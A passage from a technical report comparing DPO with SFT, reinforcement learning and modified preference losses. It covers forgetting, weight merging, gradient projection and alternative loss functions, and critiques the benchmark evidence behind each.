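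Two further tests suggest that forgetting depends more on the outputs a model learns to produce than on the training algorithm. In the digit task, a network trained with SFT on correct labels, computed to change the network as little as possible, forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers written by a model that had been through reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning.

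*RL's Razor* includes no DPO runs. The closest method it includes is SimPO, which was trained on the chemistry questions with chosen and rejected answers from other sources. SimPO forgot about as much as SFT and moved about as far from the starting model. An online method that only imitated the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. The protection against forgetting therefore seems to come from on-policy data, not from lowering the probability of wrong answers. DPO may behave differently from SimPO, though, because SimPO has no reference model and pushes much harder per token at its usual settings.

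### Is it the distance or the data?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning but are less sure about KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average fall in accuracy on the others. The results below are in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with SFT using answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

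| Training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Chen and colleagues also tested the explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) that models trained with GRPO forget little because it compares each answer with its group. Models trained with a simpler algorithm without this comparison learned less but forgot nearly as little, which left on-policy data as the main reason for the low forgetting.

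The training data had to be fairly recent to avoid severe forgetting. SFT on correct answers that the model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting, while SFT on answers regenerated at the start of each epoch caused little or none. Offline DPO on a model's own responses also uses answers written before training, whereas semi-online DPO regenerates them periodically, so this experiment gives some reason to expect less forgetting from semi-online DPO.

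KL divergence and forgetting correlated at only 0.52 in their runs. The figure pools tasks with very different typical divergences, from a few nats to more than a thousand, which would weaken any correlation. But the relationship also failed within a single task. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on general knowledge, it lost 14.0 points elsewhere after SFT on its own answers, with a KL divergence of 3.0 nats, and 11.9 points after SFT on the larger model's answers, with a divergence of 9.2 nats. KL divergence separates reinforcement learning from SFT well, as *GFT* (2026) also found with a small mathematics model, but it is less reliable for predicting which of two SFT runs will cause more forgetting.

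On-policy data doesn't always prevent capability loss either. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO on chat prompts alone also made the model worse at mathematics.

### Adding DPO to the comparison

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison that includes DPO. They trained seven instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data and tested them on 28 benchmarks. Their definition of forgetting covers refusals, verbosity, tool use and multilingual ability as well as knowledge and reasoning, and they measured each as a percentage change from the original model.

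SFT caused an average capability loss of 12.7%, and DPO a loss of between 2.4% and 2.7%. The gap remained when both methods used the same amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. DPO still reduced some capabilities, including multilingual ability by about 9%. Applying DPO after SFT recovered part of what SFT had lost. Llama models lost 13.5% in instruction following after SFT but only 1.7% after SFT followed by DPO. *MetaGDPO* (2025) also found that SFT performed much worse than DPO in a comparison on Qwen3-8B that covered mathematics, common sense and safety.

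Thede and colleagues also trained their medium-sized legal models with GRPO, and average forgetting was similar to DPO's. Their DPO used a fixed dataset, so this counts against the idea that only on-policy data protects a model. One possible reason is that DPO at β = 0.1 barely updates the model on a pair once it has separated the two responses, while SFT keeps raising the probability of every token in its examples. Their settings also list a weight of 0.2 for RPO, a variant of DPO with an SFT retention term, so the result may not apply to plain DPO.

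DPO can reduce capabilities more than SFT does. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for safety with each method. The two models scored almost the same on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests (97.3 for SFT and 97.7 for DPO). But on IFEval, which tests instruction following, the score fell from 67.3 to 57.1 with SFT and to 41.2 with DPO. MMLU fell from 71.1 to 70.0 with SFT and to 66.2 with DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, IFEval fell 7 points with SFT and only 1 with DPO, though DPO also improved safety much less.

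Capability loss is therefore not unique to DPO, but DPO can reduce capability more than SFT does for a similar gain in safety. It is unknown whether this happens because DPO moved Llama further from its starting point. None of these studies measures KL divergence and forgetting for SFT, offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO on the same prompts, which would settle the question.

### Averaging the weights

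The simplest remedy comes after training. Developers take the model from before alignment and the model from after it, and average their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + w\,\theta_{\text{DPO}}$$

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) showed that averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF reduces the capability loss. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would produce nonsense, but two models that share a starting point often lie in a region where the points between them also work well.

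Model averaging loses part of the improvement from alignment. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, found that averaged models did slightly better than the SFT model on general benchmarks but scored far below the aligned model on two chat benchmarks. In Sun and colleagues' DPO experiment on Llama, averaging recovered about 85% of the loss on IFEval but kept only about 40% of the improvement on StrongReject.

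For models trained with SFT, Thede and colleagues found that increasing $w$, the weight on the trained model, improved performance on legal tasks but also increased forgetting. Raising the rank of a small adapter, which lets training change the model more, had the same effect. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports the surprising result that averaging did not reduce forgetting.

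Averaging moves the model part of the way back toward its starting point, so when it works, the result fits the view that distance from that point causes the capability loss. It isn't evidence that the DPO objective is the cause, because averaging has much the same effect after SFT. Lu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they raised β, which improved general benchmarks and lowered chat scores.

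### Merging at every step

Averaging once can only choose a point between two finished models. Lu and colleagues wanted training to find a better point, so they built the merge into the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates. Let $\Delta\theta_t$ be the update the optimiser would normally make, and let $\tau$ be the total change that SFT made to the pretrained model. One version of their rule is

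$$\theta_{t} = \theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta_t) + \alpha\,F(\tau)$$

where $F$ keeps a random share of the entries and sets the rest to zero. Another version keeps the largest entries and resolves conflicts when the two changes have opposite signs.

They tested the rule with DPO on UltraFeedback, using Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. Across 12 general benchmarks and two chat benchmarks, the random version did better overall than both AdamW, the standard optimiser, and one-time merging. They report that it loses no alignment compared with ordinary training. It requires memory for $\tau$ and a careful choice of $\alpha$, because a larger $\alpha$ restrains preference training more.

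Training starts from the SFT model, and at each step the rule adds a little more of the change that SFT made, rather than pulling the policy back to that model. If $\alpha$ is 0.0001 and $F$ keeps half the entries, 1,000 steps add about 5% of the original SFT change. This suggests that the direction of movement matters as well as the distance. But $F$ also discards part of every preference update, which slows the policy's movement, so we can't separate the effect of direction from that of distance using this result.

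### Training separately and merging

*PAFT* (Pentyala, Wang and colleagues, 2024) runs SFT and DPO separately instead of in sequence. It trains one adapter with SFT and another with DPO, both starting from the same pretrained model, then adds both to the original weights. Because DPO never trains the SFT adapter, it can't overwrite what that adapter learned.

Merging the SFT and DPO adapters can still reduce capability, because they may change the same weights in opposite directions. Most of DPO's changes were close to zero but SFT's were not, so Pentyala and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute size of SFT's changes, $\lambda\lVert\delta_{\text{SFT}}\rVert_1$, which left more than 90% of them near zero. The table gives average scores on six general benchmarks. TIES is a merging method that keeps the largest changes and resolves sign conflicts.

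| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.5 | 58.8 |
| Separate, merged with TIES | 58.9 | 61.1 |
| Separate with the penalty, merged with TIES | 65.2 | 66.0 |

With Llama, DPO after SFT lowered the average benchmark score by almost 4 points, and training the two separately avoided the loss. With Mistral, DPO after SFT raised the average. Pentyala and colleagues still see an alignment tax there because the result was barely better than DPO alone, so SFT's contribution seemed to have vanished. But SFT alone had scored no higher than the pretrained model, so these benchmarks showed little benefit from SFT that DPO could have erased.

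These scores don't show whether PAFT weakens alignment, since none of the six benchmarks measures which responses people prefer. Alignment could suffer because the DPO adapter learns preferences for a model without SFT, and nobody trains the merged policy as a whole. The Llama result supports the view that later training overwrites earlier training, but it provides little evidence about DPO's loss in particular, because Pentyala and colleagues reached the same conclusions with ORPO.

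### Projecting updates away from general abilities

Sun and colleagues' orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA) directly targets conflicting gradients. It uses a few hundred examples of general abilities to find the directions in which a small step would change those abilities, then removes those directions from every safety update.

In a model with two parameters, suppose the general-ability loss has gradient (3, 4) and the safety loss has gradient (2, −4). Dividing the first by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $u$ = (0.6, 0.8). The part of the safety gradient along $u$ has size 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −2. Subtracting it leaves

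$$\tilde g = g_{\text{safe}} - \langle g_{\text{safe}}, u\rangle\,u = (2,-4) + 2\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (3.2,\,-2.4)$$

which is at right angles to (3, 4). The table compares the two steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

| | Ordinary step | Projected step |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the parameters | (−0.020, 0.040) | (−0.032, 0.024) |
| Change in general-ability loss | +0.10 | 0 |
| Change in safety loss | −0.20 | −0.16 |

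The projected step protects general ability but makes a fifth less progress on safety. Among steps of the same length that leave the general loss unchanged, it lowers the safety loss the most. These figures hold only for small steps, because the gradients change as the model's weights change. The projection also removes the component along $u$ even when that component would have improved general ability.

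In a model with only two parameters, protecting a second direction would leave no direction free for safety training. A language model has billions, so protecting a few directions restricts training very little. Sun and colleagues protected one direction for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and recomputed both every five DPO steps. The next table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. WildChat is a second safety test, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

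| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 15.8 | 1.9 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 42.8 | 0.3 | 66.2 | 41.2 |
| DPO, averaged with the original model | 73.2 | 30.8 | 1.3 | 70.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO with a small adapter | 87.4 | 43.8 | 0.6 | 69.6 | 59.0 |
| DPO with 10,000 general examples added | 57.3 | 15.4 | 2.6 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| DPO with projection | 85.9 | 38.4 | 3.1 | 71.6 | 63.8 |

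Projection did about 12 points worse than plain DPO on StrongReject but recovered most of the lost ability. Adding general examples preserved ability only by undoing nearly all the effects of safety training. The small adapter did fairly well here but did badly when DPO followed SFT, with its IFEval score falling to 16.8. Small adapters therefore don't reliably prevent forgetting, as Yuan's routing result also showed.

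The comparison with averaging is the best evidence that direction matters. Both methods ended with nearly the same IFEval score, but projection kept much more of the gain on StrongReject. If only the amount of movement mattered, averaging, which moves the model part of the way back, should have worked about as well. However, averaging did better on a test of stereotypes.

Tests on Qwen2.5-7B support the idea that conflicting gradients cause some of the loss. Plain DPO lowered the SimpleQA score from 3.3 to 1.6. Protecting only the helpfulness direction raised the score to 1.9, and protecting only the truthfulness direction raised it to 3.2. When Sun and colleagues computed the directions once without updating them, the score was 1.5. Projection also improved the StrongReject score on this model from 63.6 to 72.6, which the theory doesn't predict.

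Direction and distance may be closely related. In their digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that training steps with a larger shift in KL divergence also tended to point more directly toward forgetting the clothing task. Neither explanation is specific to DPO. Projection also helped after SFT, raising Llama's IFEval score from 57.1 to 60.3 but worsening its StrongReject result by 2.5 points.

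## Whether changing the loss function repairs DPO

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for DPO's loss function, most of them small changes to the formula. If the loss causes DPO's failures, a better one should prevent them without new responses or a reward model. In their inventors' own tests, several replacements prevented the failure they were designed to prevent, but a comparison of 20 losses found none that clearly beat plain DPO.

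### Limiting the margin

IPO, the squared loss with a target gap of $1/(2\beta)$, addresses DPO's tendency to widen margins without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace that tendency to what RLHF and DPO maximise. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, both methods maximise a response's average log-odds of beating another response. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, so nearly certain preferences carry the strongest incentive. IPO maximises the win probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Its optimal policy is

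$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{p(y \succ \mu)/\beta}$$

where $p(y \succ \mu)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a random response from the source of the data.

Suppose two responses are equally common in the data and equally likely under the reference model, and the first always beats the second. If a response has a 50% chance of beating itself, the first beats a random response 75% of the time and the second 25%. IPO's target gap between their log-probabilities is the difference, 0.5, divided by β. Its optimum therefore gives the responses probabilities of 62% and 38% when β = 1, and 99.3% and 0.7% when β = 0.1. DPO's optimum is 100% and 0% for any β. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO overfitted and IPO did not in simulations with only a few possible responses.

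A reward model would also need infinite scores to fit such data perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that developers regularise reward models, which keeps the scores finite and the policy closer to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, and IPO was designed to restore it.

However, IPO's fixed target can be too small to reverse the reference model's preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\beta)$ in log-probability, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours that response. At β = 0.1 this limit is 5 nats, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47 in Yang and colleagues' measurements.

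IPO also allows likelihood displacement because it controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes.

### Keeping the chosen response likely

Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Writing $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ for the changes in the two log-probabilities, the loss is

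$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_c - \Delta_r - \lambda\max(0,\,-\Delta_c)\big]\Big)$$

In the worked example at the start of the report, the DPO loss was 0.241 whether the chosen and rejected responses changed by −5 and −18 nats or by +2 and −11. DPO-Positive with λ = 5 keeps the loss at 0.241 in the second case but raises it to 1.46 in the first, above the 0.693 before training. While the chosen response is below its starting probability, DPO-Positive pushes it up 1 + λ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected response down.

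The SFT retention term, which turns DPO into RPO, applies all the time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

Some versions divide the term by the response's length. A similar term already appeared in the loss of SLiC, a method from about the same time as DPO, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

DPO's upward push on the chosen response and downward push on the rejected one both shrink as the margin grows, but the retention term's upward push does not. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the total upward push is 1.2 times the downward one at a margin of 0, 3.1 times at a margin of 3, and 16 times at a margin of 5. Late in training, the model therefore mostly imitates the chosen responses, which helps if they are good examples but does harm if they are only better than the rejected ones.

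Results with the term are mixed. Razin and colleagues found that it stopped DPO from reducing refusals but raised them by less than filtering the data did, and Yuan's models lost 30 points of routing accuracy even with the term. In theory the term should also limit over-optimisation, but the published proofs assume that if a network can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them. Language models don't meet this condition, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that the guarantee can fail without it.

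Another option is to give each response its own term. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) did this because its pairs differed by a single noun phrase or marker, the kind of pair in which Pal and colleagues had found displacement. It used a loss called APO-zero, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the implicit rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = -\sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r)$$

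In the worked example, the APO-zero loss falls from 0 to −0.24 when both responses become less likely, and to −0.30 when the chosen response becomes more likely instead. The better outcome therefore has the lower loss, but training can still reduce the loss while making the chosen response less likely.

### Changing the penalty for leaving the reference model

The DPO formula contains a logarithm because RLHF measures distance from the reference model by KL divergence, and other measures give other losses. Let $t$ be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. An $f$-divergence is the average of some function $f(t)$ over the reference model's responses. For suitable $f$, the DPO derivation still works, with $\beta f'(t)$ as the implicit reward.

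| Loss | $f(t)$ | Implicit reward divided by β, up to a constant | Value of $t$ where $f$ is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $t\log t$ | $\log t$ | 0.37 |
| Chi-squared | $\tfrac12(t-1)^2 + t\log t$ | $t + \log t$ | 0.57 |
| SquaredPO | $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$ | $(\log t)/t$ | 1 |

Huang and colleagues proposed the chi-squared version of DPO to prevent over-optimisation. It keeps the KL penalty and adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster when the policy gives high probability to responses the reference model rarely writes. Implementing it requires changing one line of code and limiting the size of the margin. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can make a response at most about 11 times as likely as under the reference model, compared with 22,000 times with the KL penalty alone.

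The chi-squared loss has a better guarantee than DPO. Let $C$ be the average of $t$ over the responses of some good policy, which measures how poorly the data cover that policy. The chi-squared loss needs a number of preference pairs proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's reward. DPO needs the much stronger global coverage that Song and colleagues described. Huang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes from inefficient use of the data, not only from a shortage of it. However, their bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best $\beta$ depends on $C$, which developers don't know.

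The new term has little effect when probabilities fall. In the worked example, the chosen response ends at 0.7% of its original probability, so adding $t$ to $\log t$ barely changes the value, and the loss is again 0.241. The chi-squared loss can keep the probability of a response in the data from rising too far, but it doesn't directly prevent displacement.

#### A loss that resists displacement

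In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, Pipano and colleagues looked for functions $f$ that resist displacement, in which the responses in the dataset lose probability. They proved that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, which penalizes leaving the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, a policy can move probability to unseen responses without a penalty. The function $f$ for KL is lowest when a response keeps 37% of its original probability. With KL, if some unseen response has a learned reward at least as high as those in the data, every response in the data must therefore fall to 37% of its original probability or less.

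A displacement-resistant function has its lowest point at $t = 1$ or above, so the penalty itself creates no incentive to lower the chosen response's probability. Pipano and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary but did not prove that it is sufficient. The DPO loss also follows from the ordinary RLHF objective, so the proof doesn't mean that every DPO run ends in displacement.

They chose the function in the last row of the table, which gives the SquaredPO loss:

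$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t_c}{t_c} - \beta\,\frac{\log t_r}{t_r}\right)$$

Unlike DPO, this loss gives each log-ratio its own β, which grows as the response becomes less likely. The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct models trained on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with those of the untrained model.

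| Epochs | DPO | Chi-squared | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the deterioration, and the chi-squared loss prevented most of it. Chosen responses still became less likely with SquaredPO, but by less than with DPO, and the largest drops no longer occurred. After one epoch, models trained with the three losses scored nearly the same on chat benchmarks.

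But none of the models became much better than the one they started from, so the experiment shows that SquaredPO avoids damage, not that it teaches preferences better. The experiment also used β = 0.01 for every loss, although the same β affects each loss very differently. If the rejected response's log-probability falls by 6 nats and the chosen one's doesn't change, the SquaredPO margin is already about 24 and training on the pair has practically stopped. The DPO margin is 0.06, so its gradient is still almost at full strength. Pipano and colleagues describe their settings as standard for DPO and did no tuning for SquaredPO, but plain DPO with a larger β might have degraded much less over four epochs.

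### Rebalancing the two pushes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, propose a correction that works with many losses. Every loss in this family pushes the chosen response up with some weight $w_c$ and the rejected one down with some weight $w_r$. The losses differ only in these weights, and in DPO the two are equal. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities and ρ the cosine of the angle between them. When ρ is positive, a small step avoids lowering the chosen response or raising the rejected one if

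$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|} \;\le\; \frac{w_c}{w_r} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}$$

Below this band both responses become less likely, and above it both become more likely. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, the squared lengths of the gradients were 4 and 9 and their inner product was 5, so the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so the chosen response fell by 1 and the rejected one by 4.

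The correction, called reward calibration, rescales the weights so that their ratio equals $\|g_r\|/\|g_c\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. Here that ratio is 1.5, so the same step now raises the chosen response by 0.8 and lowers the rejected one by 1.2. The margin grows by 2 instead of 3, so the correction slows preference learning a little. Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient lengths from the last layer and average them over recent steps. The extra computation added less than half an hour to an 11-hour run.

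Their most striking result is for Mistral-7B trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback, where the correction raised the average over six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44. The individual benchmark scores are a reason to treat these averages with caution. DDRO in the table is a loss with separate terms for chosen and rejected responses.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | BBH | MuSR | ARC | MATH | GSM8K | Average |
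|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.7 | 29.1 | 41.5 | 22.7 | 2.9 | 37.6 | 24.3 |
| DPO, corrected | 30.3 | 44.8 | 41.7 | 60.9 | 2.7 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| SimPO | 30.3 | 44.7 | 41.8 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| DDRO | 11.7 | 29.1 | 35.7 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.5 |
| DDRO, corrected | 30.3 | 44.8 | 41.4 | 60.8 | 2.6 | 38.1 | 36.3 |

SimPO and several other losses did as well without any correction as DPO did with it. The correction therefore brought a failed DPO run up to the level of the other losses, but did not produce an unusually good model.

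The results of the failed run look odd. DPO and DDRO have identical scores, to two decimal places, on MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC. DDRO solved no mathematics problems, so that model had evidently collapsed, but DPO solved as many as the models that had not collapsed. The DPO row may mix results from a broken model and a working one, or the evaluation may have gone wrong.

Other results are more modest. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised DPO's average from 44.80 to 45.28, well within the uncertainty of the individual benchmarks. Pythia-2.8B gained about 2 points on average over four benchmarks and reached a length-adjusted win rate of 71% on AlpacaEval prompts. As intended, the probability of chosen responses more often held steady during training while that of rejected ones fell. Chen and colleagues describe the correction as a useful direction for training, but not as the best one in every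 case.

### A loss for safety training

DPO can make a model safer at the price of refusing harmless requests and writing worse answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, designed a loss for this problem by deciding first what the gradients should do:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_c,\,y_r\}}\log\cosh\left(\frac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

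The first part contains no reference model. It compares only the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, and it is nearly zero once the chosen response is clearly more likely. In the worked example, the reference model already favours the chosen response by 2 nats, so with τ = 1 this part starts at 0.049 and training barely changes the pair's probabilities. The DPO loss starts at 0.693 on every pair, whichever response the model already favours.

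The second part pulls each response back toward its original probability. Unlike the DPO loss, it penalizes a 5-nat fall in the chosen response's log-probability even if the rejected response's fell further. The pull is never stronger than β/2, which keeps it from dominating training.

Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight pretrained models of about 7 to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT on Alpaca and then on safety preferences. Models trained with DPO or SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, gave the fewest harmful answers, but they also refused more harmless requests and their answers got worse. IPO avoided both problems but improved safety only slightly. Suan came close to DPO in safety and kept answers helpful. In a run on Gemma-2, Suan also lowered the probability of the chosen responses much less than DPO or SafeDPO did.

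In a test on Llama 3.1, raising β moved the Suan model steadily back toward the reference model. Changing β in DPO had no such predictable effect, and at β = 0.01 the DPO model's answers collapsed.

This experiment is one of the few to measure refusals, over-refusals and displacement together. But Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings for safety, over-refusal and quality, while leaving the other losses at their published defaults. They also left out DPO-Positive and the retention term, the established ways to keep chosen responses likely. Suan may also have a weakness with long responses. If a good long answer starts 50 nats less likely than a bad short one, the first part of the loss pushes at full strength until the model has closed that gap.

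### Twenty losses under the same conditions

The people who proposed these repairs each reported favourable results, usually against two or three other methods. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested many losses with the same code, data and training schedule. The study included about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs were the models' own answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

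For the main test of losses, Li trained the 1.5B model with 20 variants of DPO, five runs each, and measured accuracy on GSM8K. With 19 comparisons against plain DPO, a few would look significant by luck, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05. These are the results for ORPO, SimPO and the losses related to the repairs above:

| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO, in points | p-value |
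|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| APO | 48.1% | −1.7 | 0.32 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

None of the variants beat DPO by Li's standard, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that work on loss functions is largely wasted effort, since changing the loss is worth about 1 point, compared with about 9 points for training online instead of offline and 50 for using a larger model.

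The data don't support so strong a conclusion. A test that can't confirm a 4-point improvement can't rule out improvements of 1 or 2 points. Li says the design has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but this can't be right if it couldn't confirm a difference four times as large. The two best variants, ORPO and DPO-Positive, also both directly support the probability of the chosen response, which is what one would expect if displacement reduces accuracy in mathematics. But ORPO may do well just because it includes SFT, since SFT on correct solutions alone scored 54.4% in a separate set of runs.

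A bug in Li's code made it ignore the random seed when ordering the data, so supposedly independent runs were identical. Li fixed this, repeated the main comparison at 1.5B, and got the same ranking. But 12 of the 20 variants still have exactly the same final loss in all five runs, so it isn't clear how independent those runs were.

#### Different winners at different sizes

The next table shows GSM8K accuracy for the main methods at each model size. The online method is a version of GRPO.

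| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not tested | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| Online GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not tested | not tested |

SimPO was the worst of the offline methods at 1.5B parameters and the best at 7B. Li trained only a small adapter at 7B, but adapters and full training gave similar results in a test at 3B, so model size is the more likely cause of the change in ranking.

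Much of the reversal comes from formatting, because these scores count an answer only if it appears in the required form. When answers in other forms were also accepted, the 7B SimPO model scored 81.0%, behind DPO (85.0%), IPO (83.1%) and KTO (82.5%). Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal but still recommends SimPO for models of this size. Based on the same data, a developer who cares more about whether answers are correct than about their form would choose DPO.

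The lenient rule also changes the 3B results. SFT and DPO improved the model's score under the strict rule, but they lower it under the lenient one. The untrained model scores 62.9% instead of 10.7%, and the score falls to 44.3% after SFT, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO.

#### Online training and other benchmarks

At 1.5B parameters, online GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, though it took about six times as long as SFT. At 0.5B it was slightly worse than DPO, perhaps because a model that small rarely writes a correct solution to learn from. On MATH, a set of harder problems, GRPO's lead disappeared, and the 1.5B models trained by five methods all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%.

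Average scores on three general reasoning benchmarks also barely changed. The untrained 1.5B model scored 59.3%, and the trained ones scored between 59.0% and 59.5%. At 7B, the trained models were within 0.7 points of each other. All the training used GSM8K problems, so most likely little of it carried over to other tasks, for better or worse.

The 8.9-point lead doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because the two methods also use different losses. The loss made a large difference among online methods. At 1.5B, the best version of GRPO scored 58.0%, while two others scored 39.6% and 5.2%. The study had no online run at 7B, so it doesn't show whether the lead holds in larger models.

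Li's comparison is a useful warning against choosing a loss because of one favourable paper, but it mostly tests how well models do school mathematics after training with each loss. Li used each variant's published settings and didn't measure refusals, chat quality or the probability of the chosen responses. A loss could fully prevent the refusal failure that Razin and colleagues found without scoring any higher on GSM8K.

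### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would first reproduce each failure with plain DPO, then check whether the repair prevents it.

| Repair | Failure to reproduce | Evidence that the repair works |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Overconfidence from one label per pair | When labellers are split 80–20, the policy stays close to that split |
| DPO-Positive, retention term, SquaredPO, reward calibration | Displacement onto bad responses | Sampled refusals or correct answers increase on data where DPO reduces them |
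| Chi-squared loss | Over-optimisation | A higher peak win rate, and a higher win rate at the same KL divergence |
| Suan | Over-refusal after safety training | Fewer harmful answers with no more refusals of harmless requests |

Every model should also take the same tests of general ability before and after training, scored both strictly and leniently.

Plain DPO should get as much tuning as the modified losses it is compared with, because many of them make training gentler, and a larger β, a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might do the same. Filtering out pairs with very similar responses is another easy alternative to changing the loss. If runs vary as much as Li's DPO runs did, reliably detecting a 2-point difference would take about 20 runs per loss.

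The test should also include online DPO, with a reward model trained on the same preference pairs. If a repaired loss on fixed data performs as well as online DPO, the original loss caused most of the gap. If online DPO with the ordinary loss still performs better, and the repairs add little when training is online, the gap is due more to the age of the responses than to the loss.
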